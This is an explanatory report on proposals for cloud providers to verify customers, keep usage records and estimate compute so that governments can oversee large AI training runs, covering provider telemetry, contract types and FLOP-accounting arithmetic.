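# Monitoring large AI training through cloud providers' usage and network data

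## Rented computing power and why governments want to see who uses it

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the branch of cloud computing that rents out servers, storage and networking over the internet. The owner of the machines supplies the building, power, cooling and connections, while the customer decides what software to run and pays for the time. Sellers include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave, and resellers that own little hardware.

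OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, run almost entirely on machines owned by cloud providers. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that providers should watch for very large AI training runs and, in some cases, tell governments about them. Providers already record who rents which machines and for how long, because they need this information to bill customers. Any government use of these records raises technical questions about how much they would reveal, as well as legal and political questions about whether governments should have that information.

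### Chips, clusters and training runs

The relevant chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium. One server, or node, usually holds several accelerators. A cluster is many nodes joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single task.

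Training creates or changes a model using data. The software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the results are, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Each adjustment starts from the one before, so when thousands of chips each compute a piece of the adjustment, they have to pool their pieces before the next step can begin. A slow network would leave most of them waiting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that for this reason, with the technology of the time, large training runs needed thousands to tens of thousands of chips in one place.

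Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Requests are small and mostly independent, so an operator can spread them across many nodes and sites. A developer can switch the same accelerators between training and inference.

Engineers measure computing work in operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic calculation. The Nvidia H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 1,600 years to do 10^26 operations, and 16,000 of them would take 37 days. The real time is longer, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed and many runs use slower, more precise arithmetic. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, using about twice as many operations as OpenAI had used for GPT-4.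 By the end of that year, Meta had built a cluster of 100,000.

Lawmakers have adopted the engineers' unit to set compute thresholds, the numbers of operations above which a rule applies. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, for example, and was 10^26 in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. More computation has generally produced a more capable model, but training methods improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The measure is useful because outsiders can estimate it without seeing the model, even while training is still under way.

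### Providers in the position of banks

The proposal to involve providers grew partly out of a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later, but the rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted to address that gap without a blanket ban on such rentals. They expected a ban to reduce American cloud providers' market share while China focused on building its own capacity.

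Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on banking rules. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a client is before providing services, and anti-money-laundering standards also require it to keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI. Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme in which providers would verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them, look for fraud, and report to the US Department of Commerce any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The department could then require a provider to refuse service.

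The scheme needs a threshold to exclude small users, such as a student who rents a GPU for an evening. Egan and Heim proposed defining it as a total number of operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into operations. The government would have to revise the threshold periodically as training became more efficient. Providers would also have to cooperate, because a customer could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several of them, a practice known as compute structuring.

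They saw a practical advantage in controlling rented computing power rather than the chips themselves. An exported chip cannot be recalled, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster without the exporting country's knowledge. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut off access at any time, so a government could limit how much customers use and adjust the limit as circumstances change.

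When Egan and Heim wrote, US providers did not have to verify the identity of customers, foreign or American, before giving them access to advanced AI hardware. With the same checks that would catch evasion of export controls, the US government could also see which domestic companies were training the largest models and test whether they kept the voluntary safety commitments they had made that year.

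A year later Heim and Egan, now with six co-authors, widened the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The 2023 scheme had dealt with the development of models and set large-scale inference aside. The later proposal covers both, and it gives providers four roles:

- securing, which means protecting a customer's model, training data and algorithms against theft and attack
- record keeping, which means storing selected high-level information about who used how much
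- verifying, which means actively checking a customer's identity, its activities and some broad properties of its AI systems
- enforcing, which means restricting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules

Much of this extends what providers already do. They guard their buildings and networks because customers would otherwise leave, and they keep usage records for billing and capacity planning. Verifying is the larger step. A provider that only keeps records can help investigators reconstruct what happened after an accident or a crime, but to verify, it has to examine the records while the customer is still working and judge, for instance, whether a company has reported a training run that exceeds the threshold.

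Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from all four roles. They think that in many cases a provider should keep the information and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For a very large training run, a regulator might reasonably require the provider to report without waiting for a request.

Banks are one of several precedents they cite. Airlines have nearly the same duties, since they must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Some governments make telecommunications companies keep data on their customers' activity for a set period. Cloud companies are already legally required to report child sexual abuse material.

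In some respects, monitoring customers looks easier for a cloud provider than for a bank. Far fewer companies can host a leading-edge training run than can open a bank account. One provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few providers. The training runs also stand out, because Heim and colleagues have in mind workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while a money launderer's transfers may look like anyone else's.

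The comparison fits less well in that a bank is seldom in the same business as the client it checks, a difference that has become more important since 2024. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI products, and all three have invested in Anthropic, buy its models and rent it computing power. Anthropic listed this among the risks to its business when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company warned these suppliers might favour their own needs when capacity is short and might "gain insight" into its operations that would help them compete. A legal duty to examine customers' usage more closely would give such suppliers a reason to look at information their customers would like to keep from them.

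### Who, how much and what for

Every version of the proposal requires a provider to establish who the customer is, how much computing power the customer has used, and for what purpose. The know-your-customer check covers identity, including the people or companies that ultimately own or control the customer. Compute accounting means estimating the number of operations a customer ran or could have run. Workload classification means judging from usage data what kind of task was running.

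The largest customers use so much computing power that their totals are little help in identifying a training run above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At theoretical peak speed, a fleet of that size would pass 10^26 operations in about eight hours, so every provider that serves OpenAI at scale could truthfully report that the company's total had exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to inference. By an earlier Epoch AI estimate, most of the computing power for research and training in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training runs of models. A training threshold applies to a particular model, so the provider has to distinguish that model's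 training from everything else the customer is doing.

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably do this with information they largely already had. They expected a provider to be able to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate the number of operations used. They did not expect it to learn which data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

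### Who rents and who owns

All of this assumes that the provider and the developer are different companies. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five of the leading American developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed).

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
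| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own |

These are outsiders' estimates, and some have little evidence behind them. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses, and Epoch AI reached nearly the same figure for the end of 2025 from the company's reported cloud spending. The Anthropic figure relies on an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors in a memo. For Google and Meta, it is uncertain what share of the parent company's machines goes to its AI laboratory rather than to advertising, search or, in Google's case, outside customers. The cloud providers would know most of this directly.

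OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the developers for which the proposal works as described, and they increasingly depend on other companies' hardware. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. During 2026 it added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers, and it has written its own software to distribute work among clouds with different chips, so no single supplier sees all of the work.

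"Cloud" can be a misleading word for these arrangements. A public cloud is a pool of machines that many customers share and rent by the hour, but the largest developers increasingly take whole sites. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium chips at the end of 2025, equal to some 470,000 H100s or about two fifths of Anthropic's estimated total. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI leased the entire campus in August 2026 from SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank. For comparison, all of OpenAI's computing took about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Developers do train frontier models on sites of this kind. Oracle said in November 2026 that OpenAI had used its campus in Abilene, Texas, to train GPT-6 Astra,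 if a machine-written Chinese news brief, DoNews' *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*, is accurate.

A whole-site lease makes the first of the provider's tasks trivial, since there is a single, known tenant, but it may make the others harder. A company that runs a public cloud operates the machines and sees how customers use them, while one that leases out a building with power and cooling may see little beyond electricity use, depending on the contract. Anthropic's newest arrangement is somewhere between the two. Under a programme named Anthropic Direct, which began around the end of September 2026, partner companies will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centres. There will still legally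 be a landlord, but it is much less clear what that landlord could report about a training run than what Amazon or Google could.

The market a regulator would have to cover is concentrated. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26 percent of that, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures presented in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 percent each, SpaceX with 3 and CoreWeave with 2. The top three's combined share was 61 percent, slightly down from 63 percent a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, most of which is not used to train AI. Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure, and it has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft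 and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

So a rule that bound half a dozen American companies would cover most of the hardware, though a good deal would remain outside it, in China and among the smaller clouds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the top laboratories account for only a minority of AI computing power. A less well-known developer has plenty of places to rent it. Companies can also sublet capacity. Microsoft, for instance, rents some from smaller AI clouds and rents it out to its own customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. The company that owns the machines may then not know who is using them.

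A more basic difficulty is that some developers own their hardware. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's machines, or Meta on Meta's, no outside provider can observe the training. By the median estimates in the table, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together had about half of the five developers' computing power. Some companies also rent out part of their hardware. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025, some of it rented to Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents part of its fleet to both Anthropic and Google. A rule that applied only to rentals would cover those machines while Anthropic was using them, but not after their owner took them back for its own training.

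Heim and colleagues define a provider broadly enough to include a company that supplies computing power only to itself, so that a large technology firm could not avoid the rules by labelling its use "internal" or by not naming itself as a customer. A year earlier, Egan and Heim were more cautious. They thought it could be desirable for such firms to monitor and record their own use, but left the matter for further research.

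The extension is simple enough to draft, and without it the rules would favour companies rich enough to build their own data centres. But Heim and colleagues argued for involving providers partly because governments rely heavily on what AI companies say about themselves, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. That reason doesn't apply when Google's data-centre division reports on Google's AI laboratory, because the company is still reporting on itself. The records might be as complete as any that Amazon keeps on Anthropic, but a government would need its own inspectors or an independent auditor before it could trust them as much.

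## What providers record about a customer's use

Cloud providers use their records to bill customers, find failing hardware, improve their services and detect fraud. Heim and colleagues sorted the records into five categories, drawing on conversations with providers and the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. The categories are information about the customer, billing records, measurements of the cluster, measurements inside each node, and the customer's code and data. It is less certain that providers have the records that are closer to the customer's actual work.

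Providers' manuals now make a more specific inventory possible because they give the names of metrics and the intervals between readings. A provider can measure any metric listed in its manual. But manuals describe what customers can see on their own dashboards, and the provider's engineers may see more, so a metric's absence is weak evidence that the provider can't measure it.

### Accounts and payments

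A new customer gives the provider names, email addresses, telephone numbers and bank or card details, and in some cases tax numbers and government identity documents. The provider also records the internet address, time zone, language and device type of each visitor to its website. Providers use this information for billing and marketing, and exchange some of it with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit risk.

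Customers supply most of the identifying information that providers record, and Heim and colleagues think that a customer who wanted to avoid identification could fake much of it. They give no fixed period for keeping these records, which providers typically hold for as long as the law requires or the business has a use for them.

Privacy policies treat account information separately from what customers store or compute on rented machines. An earlier version of CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy*, for example, covers information that customers provide or that CoreWeave collects when they use its sites, but excludes "Processed Customer Data", which CoreWeave handles on the customer's behalf.

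### What the customer rented, and for how long

Billing records list the type of hardware, the number of machines and how long the customer had them. The provider's own management software assigns the machines and tracks the time. Providers bill for on-demand machines in units ranging from a second to an hour, and for reserved machines in days or months. Heim and colleagues rate these records "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. They add that no major provider has published its exact procedure for allocating and metering machines.

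The same management software also records where the machines are, which an invoice may not show. Google arranges its AI servers in clusters, divides the clusters into blocks and sub-blocks, and stores the position of every server. *GCE GPU monitoring guide* (abhijithmp and Ketkar of Google, 2026) gives an example in which a single query returns the cluster, block, sub-block and host of a rented machine. Position matters because a customer could use 4,000 accelerators in one cluster for a single model, but would find that much harder if they were scattered over 20 regions.

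Providers also log interruptions. Whenever a machine on Google's service stops, Google reports the time and the cause, such as planned maintenance, a hardware failure or a shutdown by the customer. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* explains that the first report usually arrives within an hour and the final one within 72 hours. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

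In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware and gave providers' billing records and other metadata the highest of four feasibility ratings, "currently deployable". The main weakness he found was incompleteness, since each provider has records of only its own customers, and no provider has records of companies that run their own machines.

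Another weakness of invoices is that they show only what a customer could have used. A company that reserves 1,000 servers pays for them even if they sit idle for a week while its engineers fix a bug. The provider has to take physical measurements to find out whether the servers did any work.

### Power and network traffic

Providers measure electricity with a meter for the building and, in many racks, power units that measure the supply to the servers. Servers also usually contain a small management computer, separate from the main operating system, that can report power through two standard interfaces, IPMI and Redfish. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the electricity that language models use, classes rack units and these two interfaces as sources of "coarse-grained" data. The data are detailed enough to distinguish a busy server from an idle one, and the provider can collect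 them without running any program in the customer's system. The building's meter is less useful where several tenants share the building, because it gives only their total.

Network switches carry data between servers and count what passes through. For clusters of its A4X and A4X Max machines, Google publishes the number of bytes entering and leaving each switch port. It labels these figures with the customer's reservation number, so it can link the traffic to a renter without inspecting the servers. For a wider range of machines, it reports how many bytes moved within a sub-block, between sub-blocks and between blocks.

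Other providers publish different measurements. CoreWeave's *Node details* describes a dashboard that shows link speed, congestion and repeated transmissions on InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in AI clusters. Amazon Web Services' *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* gives the basic network readings as NetworkIn and NetworkOut, the total bytes a machine received and sent. These totals do not identify the machine at the other end.

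A flow record lists which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Amazon and Google offer flow records for customers' virtual networks, but the customer has to switch them on. A provider can also collect such information itself, whether or not the customer does. According to Heim and colleagues, it can observe the amount, source, destination and timing of traffic between nodes without privileged access to the software on them.

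Providers collect power and network data mainly to keep their equipment working. A customer can't edit the readings of a meter or a switch, but the customer's software affects them because it determines how much power the servers draw and how much data they send. Heim and colleagues accept that a customer could change its software to avoid some forms of monitoring, but they expect that doing so would usually make the work slower or more expensive.

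### Inside the server

The most detailed measurements come from the accelerators' own sensors and counters. Nvidia's two main tools for reading them are the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which other programs can call, and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which monitors many chips at once. AMD has a similar tool for its chips.

NVML reports both the current power in milliwatts, averaged over a second, and a running total of energy in millijoules. A user can find the energy consumed over any period by subtracting the first reading of the total from the last. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relied mainly on the running total, because one-second averages are too coarse to separate the very short steps a model goes through when it answers a question. That coarseness doesn't matter when measuring a training run of several weeks.

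These built-in readings are now a standard source for researchers. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses them as its reference for true power draw and compares them with external meters for two types of device. External meters can be more accurate, but they are impractical across a large cluster because every server needs extra equipment.

Activity is harder to interpret than power. AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* lists `utilization_gpu`, the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. A program that used only a fraction of the chip all day would therefore produce a reading of 100 percent. The same page also lists the memory in use, the temperature, the clock speeds and the whole board's power draw, which together give a better idea of how hard the chip is working.

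Some providers now record more detail. Crusoe, a specialised AI cloud, gives customers a figure for 16-bit operations per second. According to Crusoe's *VM Telemetry*, the company calculates it from the chip's theoretical maximum and the activity of its tensor cores, the parts that do matrix arithmetic. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers did not usually track an individual customer's arithmetic in such detail, and that any provider doing so should set out its policy clearly in the terms of service. Crusoe offers the figure to help customers, who have to install the measuring software themselves.

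Who controls the measuring software depends on where it runs. abhijithmp and Ketkar distinguish between "in-band" metrics, which come from a program inside the customer's operating system, and "out-of-band" metrics, which Google collects from the infrastructure underneath. Customers can remove or reconfigure an in-band program because they manage the operating system, but they have no such control over out-of-band collection.

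Google's out-of-band metrics include the power, temperature and activity of each GPU. They cover only reserved machines in five families of AI machines, which excludes spot machines, the spare capacity that Google sells cheaply and can take back. This is probably a small gap for monitoring very large training runs, because a company that needs thousands of chips together for weeks has good reason to reserve them.

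### Automatic and optional collection

Amazon Web Services (AWS) collects comparatively little detail about accelerators unless the customer asks for it. By default and at no charge, AWS records the activity of a rented server's main processor and its network and disk traffic, normally at five-minute intervals. On some types of accelerated machine, it also records GPU power as a percentage of the maximum. Customers can pay for one-minute readings. To get the activity, memory use and temperature of each GPU, they have to configure Amazon's monitoring agent and make sure the machine has an Nvidia driver.

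CoreWeave collects much more by default. It installs DCGM on every server in its managed service, and the measurements are available as soon as a customer deploys a cluster, with no setup. Across all its customers, it collects more than 200 million readings per second.

Google falls between the two for Nvidia chips. Its out-of-band metrics need no agent, but customers have to set up a separate Google Cloud integration with DCGM to get finer readings, such as the traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Google automatically collects metrics and logs from its own TPUs and their host machines, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs*. *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a newer TPU monitoring program that starts automatically on Google's own version of Ubuntu. Customers can stop it by following the post's instructions, and those who use a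 different operating system have to install it themselves.

Crusoe's customers decide whether the company can collect GPU, processor, memory, disk and network metrics from their machines. According to Crusoe's *Virtual Machines Metrics*, collection requires an agent on each machine, and the company then publishes the metrics every 60 seconds.

| Service | Collected by default | Customer must install or switch on |
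|---|---|---|
| AWS servers | Processor use, network and disk traffic every 5 minutes; GPU power on some types | One-minute readings; activity, memory and temperature of each GPU |
| Google Cloud, reserved Nvidia machines | GPU power, temperature and activity; network traffic | Finer DCGM readings |
| Google Cloud TPUs | Metrics and logs from chips and hosts | Newer monitoring program, on operating systems other than Google's |
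| CoreWeave managed clusters | DCGM readings from every GPU; server measurements | No setup for hardware readings |
| Crusoe virtual machines | None of the listed machine metrics | GPU, processor, memory, disk and network readings every 60 seconds |

So a rule requiring providers to use "the data they already collect" would produce quite different evidence at Amazon and at CoreWeave. A provider could also easily weaken the rule by accident, for instance by making default data collection optional.

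Customers often have their own reasons to leave monitoring on. In a large training run, one slow server can delay all the others, and it is hard to find among hundreds. Google can search for it automatically using telemetry from CoMMA, a program that records how GPUs communicate. Google Cloud enables CoMMA by default on several of its system images. Customers can disable it, but they then lose the automatic search. An honest developer will usually want to keep the search, but a regulator could not rely on this kind of data alone, because a developer with something to hide might disable CoMMA.

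### Code, data and jobs

Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code or training data, and Heim and colleagues explain that providers generally design their services to prevent it. A provider's terms may allow access when the customer agrees, when the provider needs it to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. Providers typically audit their employees' access to customer data. They therefore don't routinely record what a model trained on or its hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers and the size of each training step).

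Some measurements describe the work fairly closely, so the boundary is less clear than it sounds. CoMMA records the timing of the operations in which GPUs combine their results, and the algorithm they use to do it. Google also has metrics for how much time a workload spends productively. Its example of productive time is the forward and backward passes of model training, which produce a result and then work out how to adjust the model. If a customer sets up these metrics, the log comes close to showing that the customer was training a model.

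Job records are another borderline case. Large clusters use scheduling programs such as Slurm, which decide which servers work on which job. CoreWeave's node dashboard shows the jobs that Slurm is running on a server and how long each has occupied it. A provider couldn't tell from billing records alone whether a customer had used 4,000 accelerators for one job or for 40 separate experiments. Job records would show this, again without revealing the model or the data. But they exist only if someone runs a scheduler, and on many rented clusters the customer runs it.

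### How long the measurements last

Providers have legal reasons to keep financial records but few to keep old temperature readings. CoreWeave collects more than 200 million readings per second, or over 17 trillion a day. Its *Service levels and limits* sets how long it keeps telemetry, and it deletes the data within one or two days after that period ends.

An operator can choose how long to keep its metrics. The example in NVIDIA's *Observability Stack Configuration*, a guide to its cluster-management software, keeps them for 90 days and allots them 300 gigabytes of storage. With that setting, investigators who first heard of a training run six months after it ended would find the invoices but none of the measurements. The data for any run longer than 90 days would also be incomplete unless someone requested it during the run. A record-keeping rule would therefore need to set separate retention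 periods for technical measurements and accounts.

### Evidence that providers already do this

Manuals show what a service can record but not how providers use that data, so Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviews indicated that providers often already collected cluster and node measurements, such as accelerator use over time and communication patterns between nodes, and used them to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

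Six interviews are a small basis for a claim about a whole industry. Heim and colleagues do not name the companies or say how many of them collected each measurement, and "often" means that some may not have. In their inventory, they therefore claim only that existing tools can collect measurements inside the server and that some providers collect them. The 2026 manuals support that description. CoreWeave now collects such data routinely, by default, across its large AI cloud, while Crusoe still depends on an agent that the customer installs.

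Heim and colleagues also cite research that Microsoft published in 2019, Google in 2020 and Alibaba in 2022 about the use of their own clusters. Google and Alibaba released some of the underlying logs, which outsiders can use to develop ways to classify workloads. The logs are stronger evidence than an interview because anyone can examine them. They show that a company can routinely record the use of a very large cluster and analyse the records later.

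The published logs are less informative about rentals. All three companies ran the scheduling software on the clusters they studied, so they knew when each job began and ended and what resources it had requested. A provider that rents out bare servers does not have these job records. The logs are most like what CoreWeave can see in a managed cluster and least like what the owner of a leased building can see.

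### How the contract changes the view

In the simplest arrangement, the customer rents virtual machines. The provider runs a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server into virtual ones and sits between the customer's operating system and the hardware. The provider can take measurements through it. Large AI customers often rent whole servers, but the provider can still manage these through a hypervisor.

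The alternative is "bare metal", where the customer is responsible for all the software on the server and the provider controls only the network. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered it difficult for a provider to measure accelerator activity on such machines. AWS still publishes one set of storage metrics only for machines that are not bare metal. But abhijithmp and Ketkar write that their monitoring guide also applies to bare-metal servers with supported GPUs, so at Google, at least, some measurements are now available without a hypervisor.

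In a data centre leased to one tenant, a provider that operates the machines can collect the same information as in any other cluster, and the building's meter measures only that tenant's electricity use. A landlord that supplies only space and power knows how many megawatts it has promised, but it may not know which chips are inside.

When computing capacity is resold, the owner of the machines can measure them but lists only the reseller in its accounts. The reseller knows who the customer is but may not have access to measurements of the hardware. In that case, neither company could report on the customer's training run without the other's records.

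| Contract | Whose name the provider has | Billing records | Power and network | Inside the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Customer's | Chip type, number and hours | Yes | Some by default, more with an agent |
| Bare metal | Customer's | Chip type, number and hours | Yes | Only what the provider can read from outside the customer's system |
| Data centre for one tenant, provider operates machines | Tenant's | Whole site for the term of the lease | Yes | Depends on who controls the software |
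| Space and power only | Tenant's | Space and electrical capacity | Electricity, but little or nothing of the internal network | No |
| Resale, as the owner sees it | Reseller's | What the reseller rented | Yes, if the owner operates the machines | Depends on the owner's contract with the reseller |

Heim and colleagues describe the difference between virtual machines and bare metal. The rest of the table is inferred from who operates each part of the system, and individual contracts may differ.

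The largest renters can also negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator, has separate attachments on data protection and supplemental privacy requirements. Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts*, part of a database of contract language, contains a clause from three contracts that forbids CoreWeave to compile statistics from its logging systems except about its own performance. The permitted statistics include uptime, error rates and "capacity utilization", so CoreWeave can still record how much of the hardware is in use. The default settings in a public manual are therefore a poor guide to what a provider may compile about its largest customers, the ones a regulator would care about most.

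### A month's record for 4,000 accelerators

Example Labs, a fictional company, rents 500 servers with eight H100s each for 30 days. The provider operates the cluster, collects GPU readings once a minute and runs the scheduler. The figures below are invented, but each line shows a kind of record that at least one provider keeps.

| Record | Entry | Does it depend on the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Example Labs Ltd; registered address, tax number, two contacts; sign-ins from three internet addresses | Yes, the customer supplied most of it |
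| Reservation | 500 servers, 4,000 H100s, 1 to 30 June | No |
| Location | All servers in one cluster, with the position of each | No |
| Invoice | 2,879,040 accelerator-hours | No |
| Interruptions | Three servers failed and were out of service for 40 hours each | No |
| GPU power | About 650 watts per chip for 26 days, then about 100 watts for four | Only through what the customer runs |
| GPU activity and memory | Active on nearly all chips for 26 days, with most of the memory full | Only through what the customer runs, unless an agent in its system takes the readings |
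| Traffic between servers | Heavy on all servers during the same 26 days | Only through what the customer runs |
| Traffic to and from the cluster | 400 terabytes in, mostly in the first two days; 30 terabytes out | Only through what the customer runs |
| Jobs | One job on 490 servers for 26 days; several short ones on the rest | Yes, if the customer runs the scheduler instead |

The provider calculates the invoice from the reservation. Reserving 4,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 720 hours, comes to 2,880,000 accelerator-hours. The provider then deducts 960 accelerator-hours for the three broken servers, which had eight accelerators each and lost 40 hours each.

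The power readings also show the four idle days, for which Example Labs paid in full. According to these readings, the accelerators used about 1,660 megawatt-hours in the month. The provider can check that figure against the rack power units or the building's meter, after subtracting the electricity other equipment used.

Without the job list, the provider could not tell from the same record whether Example Labs had done one training run of 26 days or several in close succession. Even with the list, the provider would not know the size of the model, what data Example Labs used or how well the model performed. It might have a statement of purpose from the customer, but only if someone had asked for one.

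A single metric recorded once a minute for all 4,000 accelerators produces 172.8 million numbers in the month. If the provider kept only hourly averages, it would have 2.88 million numbers, few enough to store for years alongside the invoices, and they would still show the four idle days.

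## Calculating how much compute a customer has used

A provider knows that Example Labs rented 4,000 H100s for a month, but AI laws set their thresholds in operations. Compute accounting converts the rental into a number of operations. Heim and colleagues describe a theoretical method, which starts from what the customer rented, and an empirical method, which starts from what the hardware recorded.

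### Starting from the invoice

The theoretical method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × P × t × u

- C is the number of operations.
- N is the number of accelerators.
- P is the peak speed of one accelerator, in operations per second.
- t is the time the customer had them, in seconds.
- u is the utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the provider assumes the customer's software reached.

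If the customer rented several types of chip, the provider repeats the calculation for each type and adds the results.

N and t come from the billing records. P comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several speeds for the same chip. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which is double the "dense" one because the chip skips half of the numbers. No invoice or data sheet contains u, which is always below 1 in a training run because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

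Heim and colleagues give an example in a footnote. To do 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, they write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. They don't state the speed they assumed for each chip. With the H100's dense 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, the arithmetic is:

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 × 10^6 seconds
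- 60,000 chips × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds = 4.67 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 4.67 × 10^11 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 4.62 × 10^26 operations at peak speed
- 4.62 × 10^26 × 0.34 = 1.57 × 10^26 operations

That is more than 1.5 times the 10^26 in the footnote. At this speed the customer would need only about 38,000 chips to reach 10^26 in the same time, or could reach it in 57 days with 60,000. The difference hardly affects the example's point that very few customers rent on this scale. But a regulator who used 60,000 chips as the cut-off for closer checks would miss a customer with 45,000, who could pass 10^26 in 76 days.

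The answer is sensitive to each assumption. Each later row in the table below differs from the first in one respect. The B200 is the H100's successor, with a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Assumptions | Operations by 60,000 chips in 90 days | Chips needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 34% utilisation | 1.6 × 10^26 | 38,000 |
| 20% utilisation | 9.2 × 10^25 | 65,000 |
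| 50% utilisation | 2.3 × 10^26 | 26,000 |
| 100% utilisation | 4.6 × 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.1 × 10^26 | 19,000 |
| B200 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 17,000 |

The 8-bit row is probably somewhat too high, because utilisation tends to fall when the arithmetic gets faster but the memory and network don't. Still, number format is awkward for a provider, because the invoice shows the type of chip but not the format the customer used. A threshold that only counts operations also gives an 8-bit multiplication the same weight as a 16-bit one.

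### Starting from measurements

The empirical method replaces the assumed utilisation with readings from the machines:

C = the sum, over every accelerator and every reading, of P × a × d

Here a is the fraction of peak speed at which the chip was running when the provider took the reading, and d is the number of seconds until the next reading. Suppose a reading shows one of Example Labs' H100s running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. If the provider takes readings once a minute, that reading adds 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 60, or about 2.4 × 10^16 operations. If all 3,920 accelerators on the company's main job ran at that rate for 26 days, the job used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

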